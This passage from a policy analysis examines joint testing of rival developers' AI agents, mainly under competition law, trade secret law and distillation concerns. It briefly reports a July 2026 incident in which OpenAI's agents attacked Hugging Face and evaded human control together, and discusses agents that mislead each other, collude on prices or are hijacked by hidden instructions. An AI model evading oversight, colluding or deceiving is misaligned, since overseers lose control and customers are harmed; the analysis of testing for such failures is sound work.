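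An evaluator embedded in an AI company could see much more than a visiting one. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face covered the messages and reasoning of OpenAI's agents, but it began after the attack. An embedded evaluator could have asked beforehand whether the agents could contact each other.

Embedding would also suit joint tests if two companies chose the same evaluator. With permission from both, the evaluator could act as the neutral host for their unreleased agents and read the reasoning on both sides. The companies would have to trust it not to pass secrets between them. If they chose different evaluators, each evaluator would know only one side of the negotiation, much as each company does now.

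Outsiders cannot easily tell how far Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out these pledges. Under a related White House accord, the signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, are to announce by December 31 how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A committee of each company's board is then supposed to review the company's compliance by January 31, 2027, CNA reports. The companies are also due to hire external auditors, who might have much less access than Amodei proposed. The accord's reported terms include nothing about rivals' models.

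In November, ten AI companies and six governments signed a broader agreement, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, in part "to prevent cascading systemic risks". That phrase comes closer to describing interaction failures than anything in the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere signed, but Google and Meta did not, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

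### What is still missing

Governments have also cooperated on testing. The international institutes ran a joint exercise on agents, but according to UK AISI's description, it did not examine how one developer's agent behaves with another's. The exercise does suggest that testers in different countries can agree on common methods, which they would need in order to test different developers' models together.

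Nobody seems to have publicly asked the main developers for a joint interaction test and been refused, so the record doesn't show that they would take part only if a law made them. The closest thing to a refusal is Musk's claim that his rivals turned him down, but he was asking for something else, on behalf of a company that competes with them. A government office that already receives their unreleased models might get a different answer, and asking would take almost no effort.

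The table shows what developers are known to have shared by early December 2026. "None reported" means no exchange is publicly known, though there may have been private ones.

| Type of data | Shared with rivals | Shared with governments or outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2025 | American and British institutes |
| Unreleased models | None reported | American institute |
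| Models with safeguards relaxed | OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some outside filters | American and British institutes |
| Hidden reasoning | OpenAI read Claude's, but Anthropic couldn't read that of OpenAI's models | METR, after the July 2026 attack |
| Jailbreaks and security flaws | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | Individual cases, such as Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 |
| Deployment logs | None reported, though signs of distillation may draw on them | None reported |
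| Weights of closed models | None reported | None reported |
| Results of a joint interaction test | None reported | None reported |

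## What competition law allows

In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading AI developers often say off the record that their lawyers' fear of competition law ("antitrust" in the US) is a central reason they don't work together more on security risks. Schnabel and Crane argue for a new law to protect such work. They also cite testimony by Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. But these complaints, like the Forum's own request for legal protection, don't show what the law forbids.

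Competition law probably restricts joint testing less than the companies fear. Rivals can exchange the results of a well-designed test at little legal risk. Agreeing on a common pass mark is riskier, and an agreement to delay a release may be illegal whatever its purpose.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban most business, because even an ordinary purchase restrains trade. For example, a school district that agrees to buy 500 laptops from one supplier can no longer buy them from another. Courts therefore apply the rule only to unreasonable restraints.

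A violation of Section 1 also requires an agreement between separate companies. If Company A sees poor test results and decides alone to hold back its purchasing agent, it hasn't violated Section 1, even if Company B later does the same for its own reasons.

Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts judge agreements in one of two ways. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal "per se", which means regardless of the reasons for them or their effects. If A and B agreed to charge at least $20 a month for their agents, the agreement would be illegal even if $20 was a fair price.

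Courts assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. The plaintiff must usually show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also had a benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

An exchange of information can be illegal even if the companies never agree on a price. In *Container Corporation* (1969), the US Supreme Court found it illegal for a group of box makers to tell each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. The companies sold about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States, and the exchanges helped to keep prices from falling. In *United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said that exchanging prices isn't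 always illegal, because it can make a market work better. Courts have to consider how the industry is structured and what the companies tell each other.

Information is riskier to share when it concerns future plans rather than past results, one company rather than an industry average, or secret rather than published facts. If A told B that its new agent would go on sale in March at $15 a month, the message would have all three problems, while a published average of last year's failure rates for twelve developers' agents would have none. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement. If A and B discussed their launch plans and then both postponed, a jury might infer that they had agreed to do so.

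### Sharing the results of a joint test

Suppose a neutral host runs 1,000 negotiations over laptop sales between company A's buying agent and company B's selling agent. Thirty fail, mostly because the agents interpret "deadline" differently, and the host sends both companies the records of those failures. Both agents are already on sale and the host made up the prices, so it is hard to see how A and B could use the records to charge more or hold back a product. Fixing the failures would also benefit their customers. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies should win.

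The same test would be riskier with different inputs. If the host used real customers' price limits, B would learn what its customers' counterparts are willing to pay. If A supplied an unreleased model, B might learn what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. Competitively sensitive information like this, which includes prices, costs, release dates and capabilities in development, could help rivals coordinate. Because only a few companies make the most advanced models, an exchange of such information between two of them would attract more suspicion than one between two of a hundred laptop dealers.

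Tests for collusion need particular care. If a host tests whether two developers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high when they compete, the full results would show each developer how its agent could do this with the other's. To prevent this, the host could give the records only to safety staff who have no say in pricing, or report only whether the agents kept prices high.

A neutral host helps the companies legally as well as practically. If A and B could get the same safety benefit from a host that gives each company only its own agent's record, a court might ask why they needed to exchange anything directly.

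Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have used only released models in their 2025 cross-evaluation because they feared regulators' attention. That is possible, but rivals also have many commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other, so the choice is weak evidence that competition law deterred them.

### Agreeing on a common pass mark

If twelve developers agreed that a purchasing agent should fail no more than once in 1,000 negotiations with a reference set, a court would probably assess the agreement under the rule of reason. Courts usually apply that rule to technical standards because standards often help customers compare products and use them together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects competition experts' answers on safety cooperation, and one expert thinks a standard-setting organisation may be able to address safety concerns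 under existing law.

A standard can also keep a competitor out of a market. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. The company and its allies had packed a fire safety association's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep a rival's plastic pipes out of the association's influential code. The steel makers argued that plastic was dangerous in a fire. Large AI developers could similarly exclude a smaller company by choosing reference agents that suit their own models, then describing the smaller company's agent as unsafe.

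Companies can also break competition law by agreeing not to do better than a standard requires. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. A and B would be doing something similar if they agreed to stop improving their agents when the failure rate reached one in 1,000 runs, so that neither had to pay for more safety work.

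The risk also depends on what happens to an agent that fails. The twelve developers remain free to compete if they publish the pass mark and each decides for itself what to do with an agent that misses it, but if they promise not to sell any such agent, they have agreed to limit what reaches the market. An open process, a pass mark based on evidence and an independent appeal would make the scheme easier to defend, but they wouldn't remove that problem.

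### Agreeing to delay a release

Suppose A and B discover that their unreleased agents mislead each other in a tenth of negotiations, and they agree that neither company will sell its agent for three months. Courts ordinarily treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a coordinated pause could fall under this rule, because in form it is an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

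Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to use safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association banned its members from competing on price when they bid for work, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", a policy based on the assumption that competition produces better results. One of the Chamber's experts argues that government agencies are neither equipped nor authorised to trade competition for safety. The expert fears that if they did so once, companies would ask them to do the same for many other social goals.

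Felstead accepts that a court might treat advanced AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had nothing to do with the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the chance of losing after years in court. Successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state governments can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

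The legal risk of coordinating depends on the form of the arrangement. Felstead discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if the companies sign a formal agreement with each other. Felstead considers an intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The commitments, notices to rivals, checks and penalties that would make the scheme work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

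OpenAI's charter raises a similar question because it commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own initiative, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, which would require an agreement. Felstead notes that the commitment is vague enough that OpenAI may never act on it.

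Companies can test their models together without agreeing to delay a release. The host can give A and B their results, and each can decide alone whether to release its agent. Their contract should not include a promise that neither will launch before the tests finish, although engineers might consider it a natural part of the plan. A promise to provide the models by a certain date is much less of a problem, as long as each company remains free to launch whenever it likes.

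### The European rule

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. Exchanging plans can be enough to count as a concerted practice.

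If an agreement has the object of restricting competition, such as one to fix prices, the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it had any effect. The treaty still allows a restriction if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves room for competition. A joint test of released agents would probably not need this exception, since it hardly restricts competition. A shared delay would need it, and the companies would have to show that no milder restriction would have worked.

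Felstead quotes the EU's view that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the companies contribute complementary skills or assets. Joint testing fits that description well, because one developer can't supply another's agent. But if two developers agreed to delay a model everywhere, an American exemption wouldn't stop the European Commission from bringing a case against them, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

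### Existing American protections

Companies that want more legal certainty in the United States have several options, which differ mainly in whether they protect a company only from action by federal officials or also from lawsuits by customers, competitors and states.

| Protection | Effect on federal agencies | Effect on private and state lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must use the rule of reason | The same, and no triple damages if the companies gave notice |
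| Justice Department business review letter | The department states whether it currently intends to sue | None directly, though a court may find it persuasive |
| 2014 statement on cyber-threat sharing | It describes how the agencies view such sharing | None directly, though a court may find it persuasive |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Covered sharing doesn't break antitrust law | The same |

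The National Cooperative Research and Production Act seems the best fit for joint testing. According to Felstead, the Act's broad definition of a joint venture includes running experiments, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only their actual losses, rather than three times that amount.

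This act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so A and B couldn't use it to protect a joint delay. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes the act's protection as only partial. Schnabel and Crane object that researchers who discover an urgent security risk often have no time for a formal contract, and so can't use the notice procedure. This is a good objection for an urgent discovery such as a jailbreak, but it matters much less for a joint test, where the companies need a written agreement anyway to settle who supplies the models, who sees the records and who can stop the test.

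A later amendment extended the limit on damages to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them. Three developers that used a standards body to exclude a fourth would still face triple damages.

Companies can get more specific advice by requesting a business review letter. They describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, can issue advisory opinions. Schnabel and Crane complain that both procedures often take months. That would be too long in an emergency but tolerable for a testing programme meant to run for years. The companies could submit one standard agreement for all their tests, with rules on invented prices and on who sees which records, instead of asking about every pair of models.

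In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC addressed similar fears about sharing information on cyberattacks. They had found that some companies hesitated to do so because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In a joint statement, the agencies said they did not believe that antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, rather than prices, output or business plans. Like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the statement fits the case of a malicious instruction hidden in a price list better than that of the two readings of "deadline", though the agencies' reasoning would apply to both.

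### The 2015 cyber-sharing act

Congress turned much of that statement into law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, companies do not violate "any provision of antitrust laws" by sharing cyber-threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The act also shields them from some other lawsuits and overrides conflicting state laws. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), it limits federal agencies to using the shared information for cybersecurity.

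Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but still recommends an explicit provision. Schnabel and Crane think the act doesn't cover the current set of AI risks. For joint testing, whether it applies probably depends on the failure. A and B could reasonably rely on the act to share an instruction that hijacks purchasing agents, but not to share evidence that their agents settle on high prices.

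Companies also can't be sure that the act will still be in force next month. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, but only until January 30, 2026. After another short lapse, Congress extended it to September 30, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A third temporary extension runs to December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In early December, Congress still faced a government funding deadline on the same day, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*.

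The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations want Congress to keep that provision. Senator Rand Paul, who wants the same bill to address free speech concerns, has been the main opponent of a long extension, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software weaknesses, also depends on the act's protections. Planning a permanent government testing programme around this act would be a considerable risk.

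### The withdrawn guidelines

Until December 2024, companies also had general guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaborations between competitors explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for projects they wouldn't normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines, arguing that these relied on outdated policies and didn't reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

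The loss of the guidelines may matter less for the largest AI developers than critics suggest. The general safety zone covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together probably have more than that. A separate safety zone for research applied where at least three other independent efforts could do comparable work. The guidelines would still have helped lawyers predict how officials would analyse a joint test, and smaller developers could have used the safety zones.

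In February 2026, the two agencies asked the public for ideas on replacement guidelines. They stopped taking comments in May and had published nothing by July, according to aicentral's blog post *The "Safety" Cartel*. Schnabel and Crane report that several organisations, including RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked the agencies to address AI safety work. In November, many of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance.

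New guidelines could settle several points about joint testing with little effort. They could state that exchanging records of failures from released models raises no concern, and that companies should not exchange launch dates. The guidelines wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or states, and a later administration could withdraw them, as happened to the previous guidelines in 2024.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

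On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to give AI developers firmer protection, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introducing it in the House. U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is the Senate version. The sponsors presented it mainly as a response to foreign espionage and distillation, but it covers more than that. Schnabel and Crane list six kinds of risk:

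- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security, including distillation
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks
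- weaknesses that let intruders in, if they create one of these risks or one of the four countries is behind the intrusion

Companies could share information, help each other and coordinate delays to deal with these risks. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, calls the protection a "targeted affirmative defense", which means that someone could still sue the companies, and they would then have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. They would need internal controls to limit other uses of what they learned, and would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that breaks antitrust law. A court could also stop companies that acted in good faith if their plan was reasonably likely to increase the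 risk.

The bill would help with some joint tests. Developers could cite the risk of losing oversight if they wanted to test whether their agents would evade human control together, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A test of agents that manage a power grid might also qualify. But tests for most of the failures in the laptop negotiation wouldn't, because misread delivery dates and inflated prices can cost people money without threatening national security or critical infrastructure.

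The word "exclusively" could also create a legal risk. A developer that learns how its agent fails when interacting with a rival's agent will use the results to improve its product, and a plaintiff could argue that this was a second purpose. The companies could reduce the risk by keeping the test narrow and recording why they ran it, but an ordinary test of commercial agents seems safer under the rule of reason than under this bill.

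It isn't clear how far the proposal got in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, opens by reporting that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but its headline describes only an attempt. Latta separately offered the House an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*), though the House may not have adopted it. The amendment's wording is closer to the 2015 cyber-sharing act than to the July bill, since covered exchanges "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law at all.

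Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, the day before the sponsors introduced their separate bill. Eight days earlier, an attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed. In late November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that work on a final version was under way. By the end of July, the American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on the separate bill beyond its introduction.

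### Whether developers need an exemption

Dario Amodei wrote in a September essay that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that they didn't need a waiver to talk about it. The Indian Express reports both positions in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. They are compatible if the current talks concern tests and standards and Amodei also wants to discuss the pace of development.

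Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells", because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the industry's request a ruse.

Other current and former officials doubted that companies needed an exemption, Mondaq reports. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work and promised a meeting to any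 leading developer with a concern. All three have enforced these laws and know how officials apply them, but officials also tend to dislike limits on their own powers.

Felstead agrees that many safety collaborations would survive in court, but argues for clearer protection because companies may otherwise never start them. A lawyer at an AI company has to weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the benefit to the company, and much of the benefit of safer AI goes to everyone else. Schnabel and Crane add that officials' reassurances don't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The 2014 cybersecurity statement did not settle the matter, and Congress passed a law the next year. A small developer may have even more reason to stay away, because it can't spare the staff for a long legal review.

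These arguments support clarifying the law more strongly than they support exempting everything the companies want to do. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. A coordinated slowdown would need new legislation because no existing protection clearly allows it, but a joint test does not need new legislation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

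Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or business review letters. Their answers are anonymous, and the Chamber gives no exact count. Based on these answers, a reasonable first step would be for developers to send the Justice Department a standard joint-testing agreement and ask whether it objects. If the department refused to answer, or took a year to approve an exchange of failure records, the case for legislation would become much stronger.

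### Legal duties, and data that only the government sees

A law requiring joint testing would remove most of the difficulty under competition law. Felstead argues that if a statute ordered developers to stop work when a model crossed a danger threshold, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with its rivals. The same reasoning would apply if Congress ordered two developers to submit their agents to a joint test. Similarly, under European law, companies don't breach Article 101 when a law leaves them no choice.

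The duty protects only the conduct it requires. If A's and B's engineers met at the compulsory test and agreed to launch in the same month, the statute wouldn't protect that agreement. A law that required developers to test together "to an adequate standard" would also cause problems, because they would have to agree among themselves on what was adequate, and a competitor that failed could sue them. A legislature could avoid this by having the regulator set the pass mark and decide who receives the results.

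Companies have no legal duty to follow an informal request from an official. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that government officials had known of their plan and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. White House officials reportedly told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this year to agree on standards among themselves first. If the companies reach an agreement that breaks competition law, that advice is unlikely to protect them from liability.

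Competition law is least restrictive when each developer sends its models and data only to a government body. A company that decides alone to give information to the government hasn't made an agreement with a rival. The American testing centre already has separate arrangements with five developers. If their terms allowed it, the centre could run one company's agent against another's, publish an overall failure rate and tell each company only about its own agent's mistakes. Neither company would need an exemption or have to speak to the other.

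Developers could still create a competition-law problem by agreeing with each other on what to give the government. Schnabel and Crane imagine several companies that want to provide unreleased models for longer than the 30 days in the June executive order, but fear falling behind if they do so alone. If they all agreed on 90 days, they would also be agreeing to delay their releases. The government could avoid this by asking each company separately or by setting the period in law.

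The testing body also has to keep each company's plans from the others. If an official told company B that company A's agent had failed and wouldn't be ready until summer, B could relax its own schedule or raise its prices, just as it could if A had told it directly.

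## Trade secrets, contracts and security

A developer that has settled the competition-law questions may still refuse a joint test because it could suffer commercial or legal harm. A rival might learn how its model reasons, or the test might break a promise to customers that nobody else will read their conversations.

| What a test might use | What the developer fears | A less sensitive substitute |
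|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Bad publicity, and a figure for plaintiffs to quote | An average across several developers |
| Full transcripts | A rival trains its own model on them | Transcripts of the failed runs only |
| Hidden reasoning | The same, with better training material | A neutral host reads it and reports the cause of each failure |
| Instructions and software around the model | A rival copies months of engineering | The developer runs its own agent and sends only the messages |
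| Unreleased models | Rivals learn what is coming | The latest released version |
| Versions with safeguards off | A leak helps criminals, and the developer gets the blame | The ordinary version, which suits most commercial tests |
| Deployment logs | Customers' secrets get out | Invented orders, or counts of which agents meet |
| Weights | A thief can run the model for ever | Access through an interface |

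The substitutes are often good enough. A tester who wants to know how often the laptop negotiation fails needs only the failure rate. Discovering that the two agents interpret "deadline" differently requires transcripts of some failed runs, but probably not the agents' hidden reasoning, and certainly not their weights.

### Why transcripts are worth more than scores

Distillation involves a strong "teacher" model and a weaker "student". The copier sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the standard measure of the student's error. For one answer, it is

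error = − sum of log P(next token, given the question and the tokens so far)

Here P is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher chose. A token the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the error, and one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.11. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the total error. A transcript of 2,000 tokens therefore provides 2,000 small corrections, while a report that the agent failed in 3% of runs provides none.

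Hidden reasoning is particularly valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. According to Ma and colleagues, a student can learn more from it than from questions and answers alone, so people increasingly try to distil the reasoning abilities of the most advanced models. In the laptop negotiation, B's messages show what its agent offered, but the agent's hidden reasoning might also show why it refused $350 and accepted $360.

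Developers often show users a brief summary instead of the full reasoning trace (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*). But in experiments with small models, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that summaries still contained enough information to pass on much of the teacher model's reasoning ability.

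How much a rival could learn from a joint test depends partly on whether it could buy the same material. Suppose B's sales agent sends ten messages in each of 1,000 negotiations with A's agent. A would receive 10,000 messages if it saw every transcript. If B's model took part in all 11 of its pairings with other developers' models, it would send 110,000 messages. The messages would mostly concern the price and delivery of laptops, and A could buy similar ones if the model is already on sale. The danger is greater when the test includes hidden reasoning or an unreleased model, because A can't buy those.

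### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Most of the public figures on distillation come from one company, Anthropic. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

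The later numbers are much larger. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The table shows the counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. The daily averages are each count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
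|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Outsiders can't easily check these counts because they come from Anthropic's private logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The totals also include uses of Claude other than copying. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their own models' work, while Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up material it had already collected. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a student model improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the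 gains "substantial", but the company can't measure them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

The American government supports the general accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and describes the extraction of billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Unlike Anthropic's table, its list includes StepFun and omits Xiaomi. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected such claims. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out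 that the American developers have also faced wide accusations of training on material without permission.

These campaigns show that transcripts are valuable, but they are weak evidence that a partner in a joint test would misuse them. The accused companies used fake accounts and intermediaries to hide their identities, whereas Company A would sign a contract under its own name, and B would know exactly which transcripts A had received. A leak to a third party is a more realistic worry. Anthropic says that some developers bought saved conversations from resellers, and an archive of joint tests that included the hidden reasoning would be more valuable than most of those.

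Defences against distillation can also distort a test. The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. A tester who sends a thousand similar laptop orders from one account may be mistaken for a copier, and would then measure the defence instead of the agent. In one such defence, Ma and colleagues rewrote a teacher model's reasoning while keeping its answers correct, which cut the accuracy of student models trained on that reasoning by up to 61.3%. Each developer in a joint test should therefore exempt the tester's account from these defences and confirm in writing that it has done so.

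### Trade secret law

Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that US law generally treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses almost the same test. Weights, unreleased models and an agent's private instructions would usually qualify, but a reply that B's sales agent sends to every customer who asks about delivery would not.

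If B gives A its agent's hidden reasoning for a joint test without a confidentiality agreement, B may fail the reasonable efforts requirement and lose trade secret protection, even against a third company that obtains the reasoning later. With an agreement, B keeps its protection and can sue A for misuse.

Trade secret law is less helpful against distillation from a public model. Both American and European law generally let a buyer study a product it obtained lawfully. Using fake accounts weakens that defence, because American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. But a developer would still have to show that the answers it sells to millions of people contain a secret. Developers therefore rely heavily on their terms of use.

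A company has no general right to withhold trade secrets from a regulator. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose information to authorities or the public in the public interest, and the EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep the secrets they obtain under it confidential. US federal officials can be prosecuted for revealing trade secrets without legal authority, and agencies can withhold trade secrets when responding to public records requests. It is harder to say what happens when a law requires the government to pass a secret on.

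### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which is still the leading case.

To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on their health and environmental effects. The company said it had spent more than $23 million producing the data. In 1978, Congress changed the law to let the EPA use one company's data to assess a competitor's product, in some cases with payment from the competitor. The EPA could also disclose much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that Congress had taken its property.

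The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. They are valuable because the owner can keep others from using them, so the owner largely loses that value once the government reveals them. But whether the government had "taken" Monsanto's data depended on what the company could reasonably have expected under the law when it submitted them, and that law had changed twice.

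- Until October 1972, the pesticide statute didn't promise confidentiality. Monsanto had no firm basis for expecting it, so disclosure of these data was not a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute promised that the EPA would not disclose them or use them for a competitor without permission. If the EPA broke that promise, it could be a taking.
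- After September 1978, Monsanto knew the new rules and submitted its data anyway in return for permission to sell. Disclosure on those terms was not a taking.

Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block the law, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

For AI, the timing of a government's promises may therefore matter as much as their content. Suppose the American testing centre promises A in 2026 that its transcripts will stay confidential, and Congress orders the centre to publish them in 2028. A would resemble Monsanto in the middle period and have a good claim for compensation. If Congress instead announced in 2027 that developers must submit transcripts for publication with any model they release after 2028, A could decide whether to release a model on those terms.

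That second argument may be weaker for AI than for pesticides, because an American AI developer generally needs no licence, whereas Monsanto couldn't sell a pesticide without the EPA's approval. In *Horne* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling produce in ordinary commerce isn't a special benefit that the government can offer in return for property. A federal appeals court had rejected a similar bargain in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to disclose each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The court held that this was a taking, even though the companies could have avoided it by not selling cigarettes in the state.

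A joint-testing law would be legally safer if the regulator kept the transcripts and gave rivals only what they needed to fix their own agents. The developer's secret would then keep most of its value. The law could still require failure rates to be published, since they reveal very little about how a model works.

### xAI's challenge in California

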